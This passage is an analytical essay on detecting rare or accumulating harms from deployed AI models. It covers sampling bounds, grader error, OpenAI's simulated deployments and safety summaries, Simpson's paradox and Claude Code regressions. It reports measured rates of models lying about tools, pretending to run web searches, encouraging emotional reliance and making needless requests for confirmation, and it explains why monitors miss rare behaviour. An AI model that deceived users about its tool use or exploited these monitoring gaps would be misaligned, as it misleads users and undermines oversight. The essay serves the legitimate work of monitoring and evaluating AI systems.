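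4. Dividing the shocks differently among the torturers does not make what any of them does less wrong.
5. Therefore each harmless torturer acts as wrongly as each traditional torturer, although none of them makes any victim perceptibly worse off.

Most of the dispute is about step 4, which Parfit defends in two ways. First, he argues that each harmless torturer adds a little suffering to each of a thousand lives, which makes a large total. This requires pain to get worse without the sufferer noticing, which many people don't believe is possible. For them, Parfit argues instead that the torturers together cause agony, and that it is wrong to take part in a set of acts that together do this.

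In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky objects to the argument that individuals are to blame because they belong to a group that causes harm. If one torturer's shock makes no difference to the pain, it is unclear why that torturer belongs to the group that causes it. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain what makes someone a member of the group.

This objection has less force against the developer of a deployed model. The harmless torturers are a thousand separate people, and each can point to the others, whereas one company runs all of a deployment's sessions. The company is more like a traditional torturer, who delivers all thousand shocks, except that the company doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Judging each session only by whether it did noticeable harm treats one company's conduct as if it were that of many unrelated people.

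McMahan adds a variation that bears on the difference between build-up harms and frequency harms. Each of a thousand *inflictors* now gives one barely perceptible shock to each person in a different group of a thousand. A million people feel a trivial annoyance, and nobody is in agony. Each inflictor causes as much total suffering as a harmless torturer, but McMahan judges the inflictors' acts less seriously wrong because they don't contribute to great suffering in anyone. By this reasoning, 90 small nudges to one troubled man are worse than one nudge to each of 90 people, and the savers' extra fees are less serious than one would think from the $50 million total.

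McMahan also thinks it doesn't matter whether the rest of a victim's pain comes from other torturers or from natural causes. A developer that knowingly worsened a user's distress could not excuse itself on the grounds that most of it came from elsewhere. McMahan's torturers act deliberately, though, and a developer that had no way of knowing that it was doing so would be much less to blame.

### Whether imperceptible effects can add up

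The main objection to Parfit is the *no-difference argument*, which *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) sets out and then rejects. In the example, a machine causes a victim discomfort on a scale from 0 (none) to 1,000 (horrible), and a thousand people each raise it by one level. The victim cannot tell neighbouring levels apart, so if discomfort is bad only because of how it feels, no single step makes the victim worse off. A further premise is that an act certain to make nobody worse off is permissible. Every step would therefore be permissible, even though together they end in horrible discomfort.

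Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that the steps cannot all feel the same. The victim answers no to "Are you in pain?" at level 0 and yes at level 1,000. If every level felt exactly like the one below it, the answer could never change. The change between levels may be as slight as reporting mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10. Two levels may also seem identical side by side but differ when the victim compares each with level 0. Likewise, this week's conversations may read like last week's and still differ from a baseline taken months ago.

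Kagan concludes that cases of this kind all work through triggers. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases don't affect its orders, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase leads to one more chicken. Similarly, one leaning answer will almost certainly not change who wins the election, but it has a tiny chance of doing so, and the stakes are large. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, similarly argues that many tiny differences and a few large triggered ones produce about the same expected harm.

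Elga says that Nefsky and others object that these replies depend on how reliably people report their experiences, or on disputed views about vague words. Gunnemyr argues that a trigger point need not be perceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, passing such a point might cause no harm that counts.

Elga's own reply avoids these disputes by comparing two lotteries. One gives the victim a random level from 0 to 999. The other uses the same draw but adds one level, so its range is 1 to 1,000. If no single step makes the victim worse off, swapping the lower lottery for the higher one cannot make the victim worse off, whichever number comes up. But both lotteries give levels 1 to 999 the same chances, and they differ only in that the higher one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 1,000, which is horrible discomfort, where the lower one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 0, which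 is no discomfort. The higher lottery is obviously worse, so the no-difference argument must have a false premise.

The argument fails regardless of what the victim can perceive. That removes a general reason for ignoring small effects, but whether a particular effect adds up is still a factual question. The effect of mild flattery, for example, might accumulate over 90 evenings or fade by the next morning.

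### Small risks to many people

Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion but finds his arguments for it highly questionable, and prefers to assess such effects as risks. This approach suits deployed models, where a mild fault may do nothing in most sessions but contribute to serious harm in a few. The number of serious cases depends on how the risk is spread among users.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in the 1980s that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, compared with at least 13 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 and over. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, and so had 51% of the affected babies, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%.

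A deployment could follow the same pattern. Suppose 1% of a million users are vulnerable and have a 50 in 100,000 chance of serious harm in a year, while the rest have a 2 in 100,000 chance. The vulnerable group would have 5 cases and everyone else about 20. Fully protecting the vulnerable group would prevent only a fifth of the harm, while halving every user's risk would prevent half.

The pattern Rose describes is possible but may not hold here. If the vulnerable 1% of users had more than 99 times the risk of other users, most cases would be among them. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress give the size of such groups but not their risk.

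Rose also warned that a cause is hard to find when everyone is exposed to it. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people would suggest that the disease was genetic. Similarly, if everyone uses the same over-agreeable model, comparing harmed users with unharmed ones may show only that the harmed users were lonelier or more unwell. An investigator would need to compare the model's users with users of a different model, or with an earlier period, to see the model's contribution.

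### OpenAI's safety summaries

Some harms that build up across sessions become visible if the model has information from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes *safety summaries*, which carry a small amount of this information from one conversation to another.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about earlier signs of danger. The system keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. A request that would look ordinary on its own may then lead ChatGPT to calm the user, withhold details or suggest safer alternatives. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create notes, how much history to include and how long to consider it. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

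OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. It reports these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the results for several conversations are relevant to the summaries, because the results for one long conversation reflect better use of context within a session, which OpenAI also trained for.

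OpenAI doesn't give the starting success rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. But a rate that rose by 52% must have started below 66%, or it would have ended above 100%. So before the change, ChatGPT must have missed the intended response in at least a third of these deliberately difficult cross-conversation tests of harm to others.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistake in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. It does not report how often the system writes notes about people who are not at risk.

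The summaries might do little for the man who suspects his colleagues. If he never mentions suicide or violence, his conversations fall outside their scope. They are also designed to record signs of danger from the user, but his trouble comes partly from how often the model has agreed with him. Notes about individual users also can't reveal a slant in the model's answers to millions of voters.

Monitoring users across sessions reduces their privacy. OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that turning off memory and personalisation does not turn off the safety features that draw on earlier conversations. Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. When automated systems flag an account for possible violence, human reviewers may look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment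 to community safety* (2026).

The conflict is sharper for businesses that pay for *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI keeps neither their prompts nor the model's replies. The safety checks compatible with that promise have judged each interaction separately, so they can miss misuse that people divide among sessions that each look innocent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The content would stay either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff would see only the type and severity of a problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos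 5 models.

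## How rare behaviour escapes sampling and graders

A developer that keeps every transcript still has to find the few that matter. If a behaviour occurs in 2 sessions per 100,000, a reviewer reading transcripts at random will find about one case in every 50,000. An automatic grader can label every session, but at such low rates its false alarms can far outnumber the real cases.

### What a clean sample rules out

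Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of sessions, and a reviewer checks n sessions chosen at random. Each session has a probability of 1 − p of being free of the behaviour, so the chance that the reviewer finds no case at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 2 of every 100,000 sessions, a reviewer who reads 10,000 sessions has an 82% chance of finding no examples of it. After 100,000 sessions, the chance is still 14%.

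The same formula gives the most that a clean sample can rule out. Take the highest rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n random sessions contain no case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 500 clean sessions, the rate could still be 600 per 100,000. The reviewer in the worked example found nothing in 10,500 sessions and could rule out only an average rate above about 29 per 100,000, which the real rate never reached. Lowering the bound to 2 per 100,000 takes 150,000 clean sessions, or nearly six years of reading at 500 a week.

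In practice, reviewers miss some cases of a rare behaviour. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs twice as many clean sessions for the same assurance as one who notices them all. Several sessions from one person also give less assurance than the same number from different people, because someone who triggers a behaviour once is likely to trigger it again.

### How many sessions it takes to see a doubling

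Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes far more sessions than setting an upper bound on its rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that fails once in 100,000 runs. The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of runs, so reducing the error to a tenth of the rate takes about 10 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number, because a count of k failures has a typical chance error of about √k.

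To detect a change, a developer has to compare two such counts. If the rate is r₀ in one period and r₁ in a later one, the usual approximation for the number of sessions needed from each period is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which is the probability of detecting a real change of this size. For a doubling, the formula reduces to about 23.5/r₀ sessions, enough to expect about 24 cases before the change and 47 after it.

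| Rate per 100,000 sessions | Clean sessions needed to rule it out | Sessions needed from each period to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.01 (one in 10 million) | 30 million | 240 million |

One reader checking 500 transcripts a week would need 45 years to read 1.2 million sessions. A tenfold rise, from 2 to 20 per 100,000, is much easier to detect, but still requires about 55,000 sessions from each period, which is two years of reading per period. If the developer already knows the baseline precisely from a long run of earlier counts, detecting a doubling takes about half as many new sessions.

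These numbers are all small compared with the 70 million sessions a week in the worked example. Developers turn to graders because they have too few people to read the sessions.

### Grading every session

A grader that labels every session removes sampling error, because nothing is left out of the count. Its own errors remain, and two numbers describe them. *Sensitivity* (s) is the share of sessions with the behaviour that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate (f) is the share of sessions without the behaviour that it flags anyway. If the true rate is r, then

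flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent, and the true rate rises tenfold.

| Per 100,000 sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 2 | 20 |
| Real cases flagged | 1.8 | 18 |
| Clean sessions flagged | 100 | 100 |
| All flags | 102 | 118 |
| Share of flags that are false | 98% | 85% |

The tenfold rise shows up as a 16% increase in flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates rates below a certain point and understates those above it. For this grader, with false-positive rate f and sensitivity s, that point is f/(f + 1 − s), or about 1% of sessions, so it would overstate the rate of almost any behaviour rare enough for a human reader to miss.

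With 70 million sessions a week, a 16% increase in flags is far too large to be chance. Weekly flags rise from about 71,000 to 83,000, and chance would move the count by only a few hundred. But an increase in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.116% would have the same effect.

This can happen even if nobody changes the grader. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05% of sessions without fiction but 0.55% of those involving fiction, where characters say alarming things. If fiction grows from 10% of the traffic to just over 13%, the overall false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.116%. The average rate changes even though the grader treats each kind of session as it did before, which limits Kaplan's argument that a grader's constant faults cancel out in comparisons over time.

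Checking for such a shift by hand is impractical because telling 0.1% from 0.116% would take about 650,000 hand-labelled sessions from each period. That is more than ten times as many as careful readers would need to detect the tenfold rise without a grader.

Poor sensitivity is also a problem, and it is harder to notice because a missed case leaves no flag to examine. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used generated test conversations to study an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in a set of 100 conversations, but the product's automatic check passed all 100, so anyone monitoring its results would have seen a failure rate of zero. By the rule of three, the check's sensitivity to such defects was probably below 13%. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software that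 decided whether a conversation passed never used those notes. It checked only for crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions. The study covered one small company's product, so the 13% figure can't be generalised to other graders.

Good graders can do much better than the one in the example. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, as a grader and measured 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 turns. The measured rate includes any false positives, so the grader's false-positive rate cannot have been above 3.7 per 100,000, or 0.0037%. With a false-positive rate of 3 per 100,000 and the same 90% sensitivity, a rise in unsafe replies from 2 to 20 per 100,000 would move the flagged rate from about 5 to 21 per 100,000, which is hard to miss. However, this kind of grading takes a lot of computation for every reply, and the measured rate alone cannot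 show how many of the flagged replies were actually unsafe.

### Repairing the count

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one:

r = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the exact error rates, it recovers the rates of 2 and 20 in the example. But the developer has to estimate f from hand-labelled sessions, and even with 100,000 clean ones, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 11 per 100,000, which is too large to distinguish a rate of 2 from zero.

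Grading more traffic can't make up for having few hand labels. Lee and colleagues show that the uncertainty comes partly from the graded sessions and partly from the hand-labelled ones, and more grading reduces only the first part. In one of their examples, about 200 hand labels narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points. That may be good enough for comparing models on a test, but it is too wide for measuring rare behaviour, because ten percentage points is 10,000 sessions in every 100,000.

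The correction can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to AI systems that sometimes recommend titles missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the grader's specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. If a grader flags nothing, as in the food-ordering case, there is no signal to correct.

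A subtler failure comes from using the same grader error rates for two different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI graders mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one grader was barely better than guessing on one model's answers and moderately good on the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models gave an apparently confident result that the better model was worse. Those graders were much weaker than the one in the example, but a developer takes the same risk if it measures its grader's error rates on last year's model and applies them to this year's.

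Second-stage review, in which people read a random sample of the flagged sessions, is far more effective than estimating how many flags are false. In 1,000 flagged sessions, they would find about 18 real cases before the rise and 153 after it. Finding 18 cases in a random sample of all sessions would require reading about 900,000. A second, slower grader can do some of this review, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

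The reviewers have to be very accurate, though. If they wrongly confirm just 2% of the false flags, they will report about 38 cases at first and 170 later, and the tenfold rise will look fivefold. They also don't see the cases the grader missed. In the example, the unflagged sessions contain 2 real cases per 100,000 after the rise, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 of them to find one. Developers therefore tend to measure sensitivity on cases they already know about, which may be easier to recognise than the unknown ones. If the behaviour takes a new form that the grader misses, the confirmed count can fall while the true rate rises.

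Another remedy is *stratified sampling*, which means reading more sessions from the slices where trouble is likely, then weighting the results by each slice's share of the traffic. Suppose 2 in 100,000 sessions contain bad medical advice, and 90% of those cases fall in the 1% of sessions that concern medicines. Someone who reads 5,000 sessions about medicines can expect to find 9 cases, compared with 0.1 in 5,000 sessions drawn from all traffic.

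Stratified sampling works well as long as the behaviour stays where the developer expects it, but it is weak at detecting rare behaviour in the other 99% of sessions. If the reviewer also reads 5,000 of those and finds nothing, the rate there could still be as high as 60 per 100,000 by the rule of three. If the reviewer finds one case, it adds about 20 per 100,000 to the overall estimate, because it represents many unread sessions. That is as much as the entire rise in the example.

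Failures tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues gave small models thousands of variations on school arithmetic problems. In one problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned which values caused failures, tested those more often and reweighted the results, so they needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. Unlike a developer watching conversations, they had written the problems and knew every value that could vary and every right answer.

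### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues, which OpenAI released in June 2026, is the most detailed public account of how well a developer can forecast rates like these. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
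3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader for each tracked behaviour and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The 20 tracked behaviours included hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tools. The graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so the study could not measure harm that builds up over many sessions.

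Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation after the model came out and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had seen the real rates.

OpenAI's usual method, Challenging Prompts, tests each model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases and nine kinds of forbidden content, there were 13 cases where the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The best-known result is that the simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

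The gap between the two methods is less certain than it looks. They disagreed on only five of the 13 occasions, and three of those concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the score was 20 out of 27 against 16. Developers also can't know before release which behaviours will change by a factor of 1.5.

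On the size of the rates, the simulation failed to beat the simplest possible forecast, that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better where rates moved a lot, winning on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4:

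| Behaviour (per 100,000 turns) | Measured with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was almost exactly right, with a predicted threefold rise. For calculator hacking, the pretended web searches mentioned earlier, the forecast was a fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but the rate tripled. Encouraging emotional reliance was forecast to fall slightly, but it rose about two-and-a-half-fold.

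To find the source of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The largest errors persisted, so differences between the simulation and the real product probably caused most of them. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate replies, which they have since replaced. Tools are harder to simulate because a simulated agent cannot safely edit real files. In a separate test on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model made up the tools' responses. When that model was given the original session, a copy of the code and past tool results, a GPT-5.4 grader could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones.

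Users' behaviour seems to have mattered less over these few months. Chance, as well as changed system prompts, may partly explain why the typical rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. The GPT-5.2 sample averages fewer than 30,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear once or twice a week. Week-to-week swings in such small numbers are weak evidence of drift.

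OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5, but says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be found reliably. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and calculated that a behaviour would need a rate of at least about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations to be nearly certain of appearing that often in 700,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but would happen about seven times a week in a deployment with 70 million sessions a week.

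Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

Jones and colleagues try to estimate the probability of behaviours too rare to appear in a simulation by extrapolating from test queries. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls in a roughly straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores. A test of 1,000 queries shows how risk grows from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, and extending the line gives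 an estimate for the top 0.001%, which a deployment of 100,000 queries would reach.

Ten points are few to base a forecast on, and an unlucky choice of test queries can skew the fitted line. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad output across a larger deployment, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to detect a doubling of the risk.

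*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the amount of computation needed to measure each query's probability of producing a harmful answer. It first shows why one reply per query is too few. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked each one once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

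*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful outputs. Researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that misbehaves often, sample from that version, and weight each harmful output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model. Innocent rewording of a request can also change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

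*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's replies. The researchers generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, create variations whose results are at least as bad, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the prompts are strings assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often anything happens in deployment.

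Jones and colleagues suggest using elicitation probabilities for monitoring. A developer could track the highest probability among recent queries and see it rise before the behaviour became common. They did not test this on live traffic. The method would still depend on a grader that recognises the behaviour, and on someone having thought to look for it.

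## Averages that hide a change in one group or one trait

Even an exact count of every case can mislead a developer who looks only at the total. A deployment serves many groups of users, and its developer may score the model on many traits. When the model gets worse for only one group or on only one trait, the average hardly moves. If the mix of users also shifts, the average can improve while the model gets worse for every group.

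### Splitting a change into mix and behaviour

Suppose a developer divides all sessions into slices that do not overlap, such as topics or languages. If slice k makes up a share wₖ of the traffic and has a rate rₖ, the overall rate is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

Both the shares and the rates can change from one period to the next. The change in the overall rate then splits exactly into two sums:

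change in r = Σ (change in rₖ) × (average wₖ) + Σ (change in wₖ) × (average rₖ)

Each average is the mean of the values in the two periods. The first sum measures the change due to behaviour within slices, and the second measures the change due to traffic mix. In the earlier example, where the share of personal conversations grew, the first sum is zero, so the whole rise came from the mix.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* traces it to questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from differences in their ages. According to *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, the method works whenever a quantity is the product of two others, one of which is generally a composition, such as the share of people in each age group.

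*Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* describes a case in which a changing age mix hid much of a rise in dengue risk. Between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024, the country's annual dengue rate rose by 24.6 per 100,000 people. Higher risk within age groups would alone have raised it by 43.9. But children, who catch dengue most often, had become a smaller share of the population, and the change in age mix reduced the increase by 19.3. The overall rate therefore rose by little more than half of what the higher risk alone would have produced.

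### A small slice that gets ten times worse

Suppose 2% of a deployment's sessions are in one language, and the model gives dangerous advice about medicines in 5 of every 100,000 sessions in that language. In the other 98% of sessions, the rate is 20 per 100,000. An update then breaks a safeguard in that language alone, and the rate there rises from 5 to 50 per 100,000.

| | Share of traffic | Rate before (per 100,000) | Rate after (per 100,000) |
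|---|---|---|---|
| The one language | 2% | 5 | 50 |
| Everything else | 98% | 20 | 20 |
| All sessions | 100% | 19.7 | 20.6 |

The overall rate rises by less than 5%. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting that rise would take about 39 million sessions from each period, while detecting the rise in the affected language would take only about 21,000 sessions in that language from each period. With 70 million sessions a week and a perfect grader, the developer could tell the overall rise from chance, but it would still look like an ordinary weekly fluctuation, and few people would investigate it.

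A tenfold rise is hardest to see in the average when the group used to be safer than most. If the slice had begun at 20 like the rest, the same rise would have lifted the overall rate by 18%, which is easier to notice. Breaking the figures down can also reveal where a habit comes from, as it did when OpenAI found that 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses contained two thirds of its goblin mentions.

### Every slice worse, the average better

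A change in the mix of traffic can also reverse the trend in the average. In this example, the model gets 50% worse at everything while programming grows from 60% to 80% of the traffic.

| | Share before | Rate before | Share after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60% | 2 | 80% | 3 |
| Personal advice | 40% | 40 | 20% | 60 |
| All sessions | 100% | 17.2 | 100% | 14.4 |

The overall rate falls by 2.8 per 100,000 because changes in the mix of groups lower it by 9.5, while changes in behaviour raise it by 6.7. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

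The drop in the rate would not be reassuring if it came from more programmers using the model. If the deployment grew from 70 million to 140 million sessions a week while personal conversations stayed at 28 million, the weekly number of cases would rise from about 12,000 to about 20,000.

Such reversals happen in real data. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) compares the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China and Italy early in the pandemic. Italy's share was lower in every age group but higher overall, because most of its confirmed cases were people aged 60 and over, while most of China's were people aged 30 to 59.

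A developer can guard against this in a simple way, by recalculating the current rate with the old mix. In the example that gives 25.8 per 100,000, up from 17.2, so the model has become half again as bad for the original users. This rise of 8.6 is larger than the 6.7 from the two-part formula because personal advice, the slice with the biggest increase, also shrank. Kitagawa's three-part version separates that overlap as an interaction, giving +8.6 for behaviour, −7.6 for mix and −3.8 for the interaction. A developer has to choose one version and use it consistently.

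Neither version identifies a cause. If more of the people asking for personal advice are in crisis, the rate within that slice goes up, and the formula attributes the increase to a change in the model's behaviour, even though the model may be treating each person as it did before. The formula also needs an earlier rate for every slice, so it does not work for a product that launched last week.

### Three changes to Claude Code

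In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Some found it less intelligent, others found it forgetful, and some said they were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes in the harness.

| Change | In force | Sessions affected | Models |
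|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Those left on the default setting | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Those resumed after more than an hour idle | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Those using the new system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

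These changes also reached two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

The first was a deliberate tradeoff. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users through a message in the program. Most people kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company made high effort the default again after more customers complained.

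The second was a mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session so that Claude can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Each deletion also made the system process text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes is why people's usage limits ran out faster.

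In the third change, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic set these limits because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems, for reasons that differed in each case. The tests of medium effort had shown a small loss, which the company had judged worth accepting. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of software tests because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in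 most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

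A drop of 3 percentage points in an agent's success rate is easy to miss. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks before a change and 57% after it. A developer would need about 4,200 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, although comparing the versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. The overall drop could also hide a larger one, since a 30-point drop on a tenth of the tasks, with no change on the rest, would lower the average by about 3 points.

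### How three steps came to look like drift

Each of these changes was abrupt, with a definite start and end date. Together, they looked to Anthropic like broad and inconsistent degradation, because each affected different sessions on a different schedule.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users normally complain about 1,000 of every 100,000 sessions, and that the three changes add 300, 100 and 100 complaints while they are in force. The overall complaint rate would rise to 1,300 on 4 March and 1,400 on 26 March, fall to 1,100 on 7 April and 1,000 on 10 April, then return to 1,100 for four days from 16 April. Because people install updates on different days and may take a week to complain, a chart of the total would show a gradual rise and fall, then a smaller one. But if 5% of sessions were resumed after an idle hour, the complaint rate among those would jump overnight on 26 March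 from 1,300 to 3,300 per 100,000, and an engineer who saw that jump would know which day's changes to examine.

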